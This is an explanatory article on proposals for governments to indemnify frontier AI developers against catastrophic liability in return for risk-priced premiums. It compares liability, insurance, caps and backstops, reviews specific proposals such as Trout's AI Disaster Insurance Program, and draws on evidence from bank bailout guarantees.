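# Government indemnification of frontier AI developers with risk-priced premiums

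## What would it mean for a government to insure AI developers against catastrophe?

Government indemnification of AI developers is a proposed policy under which a state would promise to pay the damages a developer legally owes others after a catastrophe, and would charge the developer a premium in advance. It would apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The premium would be risk-priced, meaning that it would rise with the expected harm from the particular developer or model.

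Governments already insure bank deposits, flood-prone houses and crops, and some reinsure terrorism risk, meaning that they insure the insurers, who deal with policyholders. A standing government commitment to pay losses above what private parties can or must pay is called a public backstop. Unlike most of the losses these programs cover, an AI catastrophe has not yet happened. Several designs for covering one exist, including the AI Disaster Insurance Program. They are meant to compensate victims and to give developers a reason to take care before anything goes wrong, but a scheme can compensate victims while undermining that incentive.

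### One catastrophe under four arrangements

Suppose someone uses a frontier model to plan and carry out an attack on a country's infrastructure, causing $500 billion in damage. The model's developer is worth $50 billion, and a court finds it liable for all the damage. Liability is a large assumption, since the attacker is the more obvious culprit and the victims may have to prove that the developer was negligent or the model defective, but without it there would be nothing to insure.

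Under ordinary liability, the victims win a judgment for $500 billion and the company pays until it is bankrupt. Its shareholders lose only their stake, because company law protects their other wealth. The victims collect at most $50 billion, or ten cents on the dollar. They would probably collect less, since much of an AI company's market value comes from profits that investors expect in future and would no longer expect after the disaster. The victims bear the other $450 billion themselves unless the government covers it afterwards, as many expect it would.

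Victims would also collect whatever the developer's private insurance pays. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the fullest public account of such cover. It puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at "up to $300 million", a figure that the Financial Times reported in October 2025 from people familiar with the policy. If the imagined developer had bought the same amount, victims would collect $50.3 billion instead of $50 billion.

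A third possibility is a liability cap, where the legislature limits what the developer can owe, usually because it wants the industry to survive. With a cap of $10 billion, the developer pays that sum and keeps the remaining $40 billion of its value. Unless a fund compensates them, the victims bear the other $490 billion in losses.

The company also survives under the state indemnity, but the victims receive full compensation. The developer pays the first $10 billion, its retention (the part of a loss the insured bears before cover begins), and the treasury pays the other $490 billion. In exchange, the developer has paid a premium every year. If such an event has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the state's expected loss (the probability of the loss multiplied by its size) is $490 million a year. A premium of that amount would be actuarially fair, meaning it equals the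 expected loss covered, with nothing added for running costs or uncertainty in the estimate, so a developer half as likely to cause the disaster would owe half as much.

Who bears a $500 billion loss, in billions of dollars:

| Arrangement | Developer and its owners | Private insurers | Government | Victims, uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 50 | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Private insurance with a $0.3 billion limit | 50 | 0.3 | 0 | 449.7 |
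| Liability cap of $10 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| State indemnity above a $10 billion retention | 10, plus premiums in earlier years | 0 | 490, less those premiums | 0 |

The premiums would not add up to enough to pay the claim. A hundred years of them would total $49 billion, a tenth of what the treasury would owe if the catastrophe happened. Taxpayers would therefore be the insurers, and the developer would pay them the premium for carrying the risk.

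Economists call the company in the first arrangement judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages that a court could order, so the threat of those damages does not fully deter it. Its owners would lose everything they had invested in a $50 billion accident and no more than that in a $500 billion one, so they have too little reason to spend money on preventing the larger accident. Tougher liability law does not help, because the company could not pay a higher judgment either.

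Insurance brings a different problem, moral hazard, which is the drop in care when someone else bears the loss. In the example, the owners stood to lose $50 billion without the indemnity and stand to lose $10 billion with it, so the state has removed $40 billion of the liability that gave them a reason to be careful. Only the premium can restore that incentive, and only if it falls when the developer becomes safer. Insurers also limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer, through retentions and coinsurance, the share of each further dollar of loss that the insured pays once cover has begun.

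None of the four arrangements would compensate anyone for human extinction, the worst outcome that people in the field discuss. Levine (2025) notes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to sue, so nobody will pay. A government could still charge developers in advance for creating that risk, but the charge would be a tax because it would provide no cover.

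### What makes a risk uninsurable

The insurance industry has a standard test for whether private companies can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out its nine criteria in 1982. Five concern pricing: whether losses occur at random, how large the largest could be, how large the average is, how often they happen, and how much the buyer knows that the seller does not. Two concern whether premiums are adequate and coverage limits acceptable, and two concern whether the cover is legal and consistent with public policy. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the industry's international think tank, applied the test to the ordinary commercial use of generative AI. According to CSIS, it found that generative AI failed three criteria outright, had significant difficulty with five and clearly passed one. The risk of a frontier catastrophe would do worse on the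 test, for four reasons.

Size is the simplest. An insurer must hold capital against the largest claim it might face, and no insurer holds capital for $500 billion.

A premium that is ample when claims are independent can bankrupt an insurer when claims are correlated. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim, pays about $100 million a year if the claims are independent, and almost never less than $70 million or more than $130 million. If every claim instead arises from the same defect in the same model, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. AI resembles the second case more than most lines of business do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose 37 authors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and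 OpenAI, puts the share of deployments that depend on just three model providers at over 80 percent.

Insurers also lack loss data. CSIS counts this among the three outright failures, though it names the failing criterion as loss frequency in one passage and average loss in another. As an illustration, it lists cases ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The list mixes unlike things (one entry is a $110 million claim against Google, and the Anthropic case was not about false output), but an underwriter would struggle to find a more consistent one. No such list exists for catastrophes. According to Trout and colleagues, waiting would not solve the problem, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so figures on past losses describe systems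 that customers have already replaced.

Finally, a developer knows about its own test results, near misses and security lapses, but the insurer mostly does not. The developers most eager to buy insurance are therefore likely to be the riskiest, which economists call adverse selection, and the insurer cannot tell whether a developer has grown careless since signing. Frontier models make this worse. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

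A state is larger than an insurer and can borrow or tax after the event, and no single claim closes it down. But it has no better loss data, and it knows no more about a developer's laboratory unless it compels disclosure. The case for a public indemnity therefore rests on the first two obstacles, since the last two remain no matter who takes on the risk.

### The private market in 2026

Older liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover AI claims that no underwriter priced. The trade calls this silent cover, and Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* puts it at more than 90 percent of insurers' current AI exposure.

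Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI from standard policies, which in the United States requires approval from state insurance commissioners. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2026 that commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during the year. Some are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's mention of AI could leave the defendant without cover. Insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it, and AIG, which has filed, says it has no current plans to do so. But by November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies.

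Specialist insurers, by contrast, now sell policies that expressly cover AI. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a standalone policy for smaller American firms that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). These policies are mostly for businesses that use AI, and the exclusions also mainly affect those businesses. There is little public evidence about how the companies that build frontier models are insured.

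OpenAI's reported $300 million is one piece of it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a firm owns and funds to cover itself. A captive can set money aside for a bad year, but that money is still the developer's own, and in the $500 billion example it would already be part of the $50 billion. Developers also limit their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, but that cap doesn't apply to people who never agreed to it, such as someone whose hospital lost power.

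Anthropic supplied the most direct evidence on October 26, 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company disclosed that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities that could arise from AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*), and that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies have every reason to over-warn in a prospectus, since investors can sue over an omitted risk, and this one has more than 90 pages of risk factors (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Still, Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it, and its insurance has already failed to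 fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a sum equal to 0.3 percent of the imagined catastrophe (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

### The case that the worry is exaggerated

The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from a tiny market to one worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. They also advise courts to consider each category of AI liability separately, because difficulty in insuring one need not extend to others. The new products from Armilla, Cowbell and others are consistent with these predictions.

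CSIS replies that its four recommendations are sound whether or not the optimists are right. Three aim to improve information and verification, through measures such as a shared database of AI incidents, and would bring the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect years sooner. Cyber insurance, by comparison, took about two decades to mature. The fourth is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which CSIS says would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if the optimists are right.

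A government guarantee can change a developer's behaviour even if the government never pays a claim, because a developer that no longer fears ruin may take risks it would otherwise have avoided. The guarantee also has a market value from the day the government grants it, so a government that charges nothing for it is subsidising the developer. Both are reasons to charge a risk-priced premium, whether or not the private insurance market grows.

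The two sides disagree less on the main question than it seems. Abraham and Sharkey have a good case about ordinary AI claims, such as those involving a misled customer or a botched medical record. But $500 billion is about thirty times the whole American cyber insurance business, which they use as their model, and their advice to proceed category by category suggests treating a loss of that size separately. How much private insurers can cover also depends on liability law. Under strict liability, AI companies would pay for harm without proof of fault. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the mainstream case for this rule overlooks its effect on insurance.

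Even people who sell AI insurance do not expect ordinary commercial policies to cover catastrophes. The lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would profit from a larger market. The report considers coverage limits in the billions of dollars achievable by 2030 if the industry builds shared data and standards, but a $5 billion policy would pay only 1 percent of the loss in the example. For extreme risks, such as biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems, the report looks to a mutual insurer owned jointly by the frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose buyers lose their principal if a defined disaster happens), special liability regimes and government backstops.

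## What do the existing proposals contain?

The most complete design for a risk-priced public indemnity is the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed in a short workshop paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Trout later led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In that report and most of the other proposals, private insurers and the AI industry pay first, up to set limits, and the government pays only the excess. Few of these proposals specify what the government would charge for its coverage.

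### The AI Disaster Insurance Program

Developers would have to join if they train a model with more than a set amount of effective compute. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods. A government agency would estimate this factor. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as the baseline, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶. Without the factor, increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold as methods improved. Trout proposes no figure for the threshold.

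Each training run above the threshold incurs a fee based on two sets of estimates. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security estimates how much harm each of several disasters would do. In a regular survey, perhaps yearly, developers and a much larger number of independent experts estimate how likely a given disaster is within a given period if someone trains a model with a given amount of compute. Their pay depends on a scoring rule called Bayesian Truth Serum, which is meant to reward honesty and effort. The fee schedule stays fixed until the next survey.

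Suppose the agency values an attack on infrastructure at $500 billion and a pandemic at $5 trillion. For a model just above the threshold, survey respondents put the chance of the attack at 1 in 2,000 and of the pandemic at 1 in 50,000. The expected losses are $250 million and $100 million, so an actuarially fair fee for the run is $350 million. If respondents think a run with ten times the compute is four times as dangerous, the fee for that run is $1.4 billion.

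A developer that skipped the last survey could not train a frontier model until it took part in the next one, and regular participants would get a small discount. Developers would also learn from the agency's questions which disasters to make less likely if they want to pay less.

Being careful probably would not lower a developer's fee, though. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, so two developers with equally large models would pay the same even if one guarded its model far better. He criticises the fees American nuclear operators paid for federal indemnity for a similar reason. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no incentive to improve safety except by building smaller plants. Trout also mentions an "individualized" fee, which the agency could calculate without the developer's own answers. This would solve the problem if the other respondents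 knew enough to tell careful laboratories from careless ones, but he does not explain how an individual fee would fit with the compute scale.

Trout offers the fee as an alternative to a plan by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil would have courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm associated with an uninsurable risk, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still can. Trout objects that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process, that these smaller harms may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the larger risk would be erratic. A developer might also decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety work. A fee is a known cost that the developer pays before any accident. Trout notes that one could equally see it as a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity imposes on others.

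Trout says much less about what the developer gets for its premium. His design includes no dollar figure at which the indemnity begins, no limit on what the treasury pays and no procedure for paying victims. His companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), covers the layer of insurance beneath the indemnity. It proposes making developers alone liable for catastrophic AI accidents, whether or not they were at fault, and requiring them to insure that liability up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves. He suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than take more care.

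The two papers' proposals are not fully compatible. An indemnity pays what a developer legally owes. If liability is capped at $200 billion, the developer owes nothing for the other $300 billion of a $500 billion disaster, so the indemnity would not cover it. Either the cap must not apply to disasters under the indemnity, or the treasury must compensate victims directly, which would make the scheme a disaster relief fund. Private insurers also do not sell anything close to $200 billion of cover.

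The government could instead sell reinsurance, as it does for terrorism. Trout prefers an indemnity because it bypasses private insurers. A public reinsurer charges insurers, and a developer pays that charge only if its insurer passes it on. The insurer might spread the charge across its other customers, or absorb some of it to win business. Under an indemnity, the government charges the developer directly, based on its own estimate of the developer's risk. But no private insurer then has a financial stake in how the developer behaves, so the government has to do all the monitoring.

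In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives insurers a larger role than he did before. He argues for a law that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes and push them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The law would bar each developer from using its own captive insurer, because a developer that insures itself has no outsider checking its work. He expects no such specialised insurer to appear unless the law requires one. A mutual would still need a public layer of coverage, because it can pay no more than its members and their reinsurers can.

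The 2024 program would also have a sunset clause, either an expiry date or terms that shift more of the risk to private parties as they become able to bear it.

### How the fees would pay for safety research

Trout would spend at least part of the fee revenue on safety research. If research makes all large models safer, survey respondents lower their estimates and every developer's fee falls, regardless of who funded the work. Each developer would therefore prefer that a competitor fund it.

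His remedy is quadratic financing, a matching rule from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, who had uses such as open-source software and political campaigns in mind. Developers and their research partners would propose projects, each developer would give what it liked to any of them, and the government would top up each project according to a formula. A project's total funding *F* is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions *c*:

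*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Say three developers give a project $1 million, $4 million and $9 million. In millions, the square roots are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The square of 6 is 36, so the project receives $36 million, of which the developers pay $14 million and the government pays $22 million. If one developer had given the whole $14 million, the government would have added nothing, because the formula treats a project with a single backer as benefiting only that backer.

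The rule counters free-riding by multiplying each contribution. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives $25 million, and an extra dollar from any one of them raises the total by about $5. A developer that gains only 20 cents from each dollar of research would never pay for it alone, but under the rule it breaks even. At that point, the five developers together gain a dollar from another dollar of research, which equals its cost, so funding should stop there. With ordinary donations, each developer would stop giving once its own gain from another dollar fell to a dollar, even though the five together would still be gaining $5.

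Buterin and colleagues prove the general case. Each contributor keeps giving until its own gain from one more dollar of funding equals the square root of its contribution divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions. Those fractions add up to one, so the contributors' combined gain from the last dollar is one dollar. The proof assumes that contributors ignore how the match affects their own taxes. It also covers only what contributors gain, so in Trout's scheme the public's interest in safety counts only through the fees. If the survey overlooks a danger, the scheme gives developers no reason to fund work on it.

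The match can become expensive. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that the sponsor's bill grows with the square of the number of contributors. If ten developers each gave $1 million, the government would have to add $90 million. Buterin and colleagues therefore describe a version for fixed budgets, in which the sponsor pays only a fraction of the full match. If that fraction were one half, the project with three backers would receive $25 million instead of $36 million.

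Collusion is a bigger worry in an industry with so few companies. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $10 million on their own project, which would get no match. If each instead puts $5 million into both projects, each project receives $20 million, half of it from the government, and neither developer spends more than it planned. Trout acknowledges that the rule needs defences against such deals, and against a single contributor that pretends to be several. Regulators could probably spot fake contributors easily among a handful of large companies. Collusion would be harder to prove, since two companies may genuinely want the same research.

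Premiums the government spends on research are not available to pay claims. This is a limited drawback, because saved premiums would cover only a small part of a catastrophic claim.

### Plans that put the government on top

The layered proposals mostly borrow from American nuclear law. Under that law, as Trout and colleagues describe it, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

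In *Reinsuring AI* (Southern Illinois University Law Journal, 2025), Stetler proposes three tiers of coverage for frontier AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The middle tier is an odd departure from the nuclear model. Private insurers handle recurring losses best, and a pool that covers only those losses leaves developers sharing none of the cost of a catastrophe before taxpayers have to pay. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Stetler relies on "adaptive eligibility criteria" for oversight, presumably safety conditions that developers must meet to qualify and that officials can revise. Stetler does not mention a premium for the federal tier in the abstract.

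In the AIUC report, Trout and colleagues estimate that private markets could cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain. As a rule of thumb, they assume conventional private insurance can hardly cover losses above $50 billion. For frontier developers they favour a mutual, in which each member helps pay for the others' disasters and so has a reason to monitor the other members, with the government covering the excess. In exchange for committing in advance to cover that excess, the government could ask for security measures, transparency or "premium contributions", which might pay for programs to manage disruption caused by AI. The report includes no method for setting the premium. It also recommends that the government share information, such as summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. Insurers could use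 these scores, which no private evaluator could produce, to price the lower layers of coverage.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare for a backstop but wait for data on AI incidents before building one. Companies would voluntarily report incidents to an anonymised federal database, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. State insurance commissioners would identify the losses that private policies don't cover. Congress could then decide whether to build a backstop and how large to make it.

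The statute would define in advance which kind of model failure qualifies, how large the combined losses must be and which official certifies the event. CSIS draws this lesson from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to the attack, and they did not settle the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, until January 2024.

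Incident data would help with ordinary claims more than with the backstop. CSIS's examples of reportable incidents include an invented medical code and a fraudulent invoice that an AI system approved. Congress would learn little from thousands of such reports about the chance of a $500 billion attack, and if it waited for data on catastrophes, it would be legislating after the first one. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes instead copying the hypothetical loss scenarios that the US Treasury uses for terrorism.

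CSIS also credits the AIUC report with rough sizes for an AI scheme, with $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the AIUC report uses its $500 million and $13 billion figures to describe nuclear power, and it labels the proportions of its own AI layers illustrative. So there is no agreed figure for the level of losses at which public money would start.

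| Proposal | Who is covered | Where public money starts | Who sets the price | Does the state charge for its layer? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disaster Insurance Program (Trout) | Developers above a compute threshold | Where private insurance runs out; no dollar figure | An agency values disasters; a survey supplies probabilities | Yes, a risk-priced fee per training run | Compulsory membership; participation in the last survey |
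| Three-tier plan (Stetler) | Frontier developers | At extreme losses | Private insurers for the first tier; nobody named in the abstract for the federal tier | No charge in the abstract | Compulsory private insurance; changing eligibility criteria |
| AIUC report (Trout and colleagues) | Mainly frontier developers | Above private insurance and an industry mutual | Insurers and the mutual for their own layers; nobody named for the state's | Possibly; no method given | Possible security and transparency rules |
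| Staged backstop (CSIS) | Developers, insurers and their customers | Above private and industry layers, after an official certifies the event | Nobody named for the state's layer | No charge specified | Incident data first; a trigger defined by statute |

Of these four, only Trout's 2024 program prices the government's own layer by risk. In the $500 billion example, if the private and industry layers were as large as the nuclear ones, the treasury would have to cover the remaining $486.5 billion. The expected cost of that coverage is $486.5 million a year at the odds assumed earlier, and CSIS does not identify who would pay that sum. The lower layers give developers a reason to prevent a $10 billion accident, but no additional reason to stop a $14 billion accident from becoming a $500 billion one.

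### Other proposals and bills

Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) does include a pricing model, in a scheme based on nuclear law. But her examples are medical risk tools and self-driving vehicles, which cause smaller and more frequent losses than the catastrophes Trout has in mind. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, proposes federal reinsurance for cyberattacks "at no risk to the taxpayer". That claim could be true only if the government were certain to recover everything it paid out.

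China has gone further than the United States in using public policy to expand AI insurance. According to CSIS, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for priority technologies, including AI, with pilots in three regions. The aim is to speed up adoption, which gives the government little reason to charge developers for the danger they create.

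The leading bills in Congress rely on audits instead of insurance. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would make large frontier developers hire licensed private verifiers. CSIS reports that the verifiers would return every six months and that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The FRONTIER Act, a successor that House members introduced in July, also depends on licensed auditors. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil says he would rather make developers buy liability insurance. He fears that developers who choose and pay their own auditors will shop for lenient ones, whereas an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. CSIS argues that public licensing would keep the auditors independent. Its study received funding from Fathom,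 the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed auditors.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares ways to cover failures of widely used models. It says a government backstop has the "highest tail capacity but the weakest near-term political economy", because no large, correlated AI loss has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. An indemnity's political prospects may therefore depend on such a loss occurring.

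## Would the government end up paying anyway?

A government that promises nothing before a disaster may still pay after it. Trout rests part of his case for an indemnity on this. In his view, no government can credibly threaten to let a critical industry collapse or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help, so taxpayers already insure AI developers and collect nothing for it. An indemnity would put the promise in writing and charge for it. The argument has four premises:

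1. An AI catastrophe could do more damage than the developer and its insurers can pay for.
2. The government would then cover much of the rest, whatever it had said beforehand.
3. Developers and their investors expect this, so they take less care than they otherwise would.
4. A written promise with a premium would replace the unwritten one instead of adding to it.

The possible size of the damage is the least disputed of these points, and Anthropic concedes it in its prospectus. Trout makes an exception for human extinction in a footnote. A government could not pay damages after extinction any more than anyone else could, so the prospect of saving public money gives it no reason to charge for that risk.

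### Three kinds of rescue

Charity hazard is the drop in care that follows when people expect a free rescue. How far an AI developer's care would drop depends on what the government would do. Trout's 2025 article describes several possibilities. The government could save the firm, such as by paying its debts. It could relieve the victims with money or emergency services, whether or not the firm survives. Or it could help the industry recover with cheap loans and generous contracts.

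Suppose the government compensates the victims of the $500 billion attack but lets the developer go bankrupt. The owners lose their $50 billion, as they would have without relief, so expecting relief gives them no new reason to be careless. Relief is more likely to affect potential victims, such as a hospital that puts off buying backup power because it counts on federal aid.

Saving the firm weakens its owners' incentive to prevent accidents. If they expect to keep shares worth $20 billion after a rescue, the accident costs them only $30 billion. Loans and contracts would help whichever developers survive, so each has less to fear from an accident that damages the whole industry.

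If the government would cover victims' losses anyway, indemnifying the developer adds little to its expected cost. At the odds assumed earlier, one in a thousand each year, a government that is certain to cover the victims' $450 billion already has an expected cost of $450 million a year. Indemnifying the developer above a $10 billion retention has an expected cost of $490 million, only $40 million more, so any premium above $40 million would leave the treasury better off. A government that would never have helped victims would need a premium of $490 million to break even.

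Expected costs to the treasury, in millions of dollars a year:

| Chance of victim relief without a scheme | Cost without a scheme | Cost of the indemnity before premiums | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 490 | 490 |
| 50% | 225 | 490 | 265 |
| 100% | 450 | 490 | 40 |

These figures assume that the indemnity doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If the developer grew careless and doubled the odds, the indemnity's expected cost would rise to $980 million a year. With a premium of $490 million, the treasury would lose an average of $490 million a year, more than if it had only paid relief to the victims.

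### How likely is a rescue?

Trout sets two conditions for a rescue of the AI industry itself. The catastrophe must be big enough to force an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry too important to the economy or national security to let it collapse. He thinks threats such as attacks on infrastructure are already big enough, and administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical.

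David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, disputed the industry's hold on the government in November 2025, arguing that the United States has at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place, ITPro reported. That is a good reason not to rescue a single company, but a weaker one if a catastrophe ruins several at once. It also doesn't apply to the victims, who will want compensation however many developers are left.

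A government that owned part of a developer would also find it harder to let it fail. Fortune (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet NOTUS in June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed such an arrangement with senior officials. AI companies would voluntarily give the government shares, and the returns would fund public purposes such as household dividends.

The record of past disasters is mixed. Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and concluded that government charity was quite limited. The oil company BP, the main responsible party, voluntarily set up a trust of up to $20 billion for claims and other costs, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The Congressional Research Service, in *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*, reported that BP paid damage claims well above its legal limit.

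The government did spend public money first. GAO found that a federal fund, financed largely by a per-barrel oil tax, had run up costs of about $629.5 million by the end of March 2011, against a cap of $1 billion per incident. By the end of May, BP had paid more than $700 million of federal and state cleanup costs. Trout still counts the emergency response as help, because BP relied on public services and funds when it needed them, even though it paid for the response later.

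But BP could afford all this. GAO judged that the federal government's financial risk depended heavily on BP and the other responsible parties. The spill is good evidence that a government need not rescue anyone when a solvent company is willing to pay, but the case for an indemnity concerns a developer that owes ten times what it is worth.

Trout also concedes that a disaster might bring a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout, as nuclear accidents did. After Three Mile Island in 1979, public and regulatory hostility hurt the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. A similar backlash after an AI disaster would make a bailout less likely, though Trout calls the two outcomes mutually exclusive only "to an extent".

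A backlash against an AI developer does little to reduce the pressure to help victims, because a government can punish an industry and still pay for the damage. Japan did both after Fukushima. While its reactors stood idle, the state financed compensation for victims and took majority control of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power. A backlash does make it less likely that a developer's owners will come out ahead.

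### What bank debt reveals about unwritten guarantees

An implicit guarantee is a widespread expectation that the government would rescue a firm, even though no law promises a rescue and no one pays for the guarantee. Large banks offer the best evidence that such guarantees change behaviour, because the interest they pay reflects what their lenders expect. The IMF (2014) explained that lenders who count on the government to repay them charge less interest and monitor risk less closely, so the bank borrows more and makes riskier investments. Shareholders benefit from the cheaper borrowing even if a rescue would leave them with nothing.

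Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, starts from a simple relationship. The extra interest that a bank pays compared with a safe borrower, its spread *s*, is roughly

*s* = *p* × (1 − *b*) × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the bank defaults in a given year, *b* is the chance that the government then repays the bank's lenders, and *L* is the share of their money the lenders would lose without a rescue. With a 1 percent chance of default and a 60 percent loss, lenders charge an extra 0.6 percentage points if they expect no rescue, but only 0.03 if they consider a rescue 95 percent likely. The guarantee therefore saves the bank 0.57 percentage points a year on everything it borrows this way.

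Researchers can't observe *b*, so they estimate what a bank would pay without a guarantee. The IMF used three methods. The first compares the bond yields of the most important banks with those of other banks. This can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. The second uses share prices to estimate how risky a bank's debt would be without public support, then compares the result with what the market charges to insure that debt. The third uses credit-rating agencies' estimates of how much of a bank's rating comes from expected government help.

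The IMF estimated that in 2013 the advantage was at least 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the United States, 20 to 60 in Britain and 60 to 90 in the euro area. On the debts of the largest global banks in 2011–12, the subsidy was worth between $15 billion and $70 billion in the United States and as much as $300 billion in the euro area. These estimates vary widely with the method used.

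After the 2008 crisis, governments tried to make bank rescues less likely and less expected. They required large banks to hold more capital, and in the United States the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave regulators the power to impose losses on a failing bank's lenders. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found that expectations of rescue fell. Before the crisis, market prices implied a 95 percent chance that the government would rescue the biggest American banks. Afterwards the implied chance was between 80 and 90 percent, averaging about 87 percent, according to *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper.

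After controlling for the risk of insolvency, Berndt and colleagues found that those banks' wholesale borrowing costs rose by roughly 170 percent. The formula gives a similar increase, even for such a modest change of opinion. When *b* falls from 95 to 87 percent, the chance of no rescue rises from 5 to 13 percent, which raises the spread by 160 percent. Falasconi, who uses the prices of share options to estimate default risk separately, attributes 28 basis points of the 34-point rise in large American banks' spreads after 2010 to weaker expectations of a bailout.

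Other measures also fell, though not to zero. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, looked at the returns that shareholders demand. It found that the most important banks had an annual advantage over other large banks of 1.57 percentage points before the crisis, 2.37 between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37 after the reforms. The estimates support both the Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body of financial regulators, which concluded that measures of moral hazard had moved in the right direction, and Hellwig's *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), which insists that the problem is "still with us".

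The advantage can also be hard to detect in quiet years. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013. In every model for 2008 and 2009, larger banks had lower borrowing costs than smaller banks of similar risk. In more than half of the models for 2011 to 2013, they had higher costs. But when credit risk was assumed to be as high as in the crisis, the models suggested that the larger banks' advantage might return. This fits the formula, in which a guarantee is worth little while default is unlikely.

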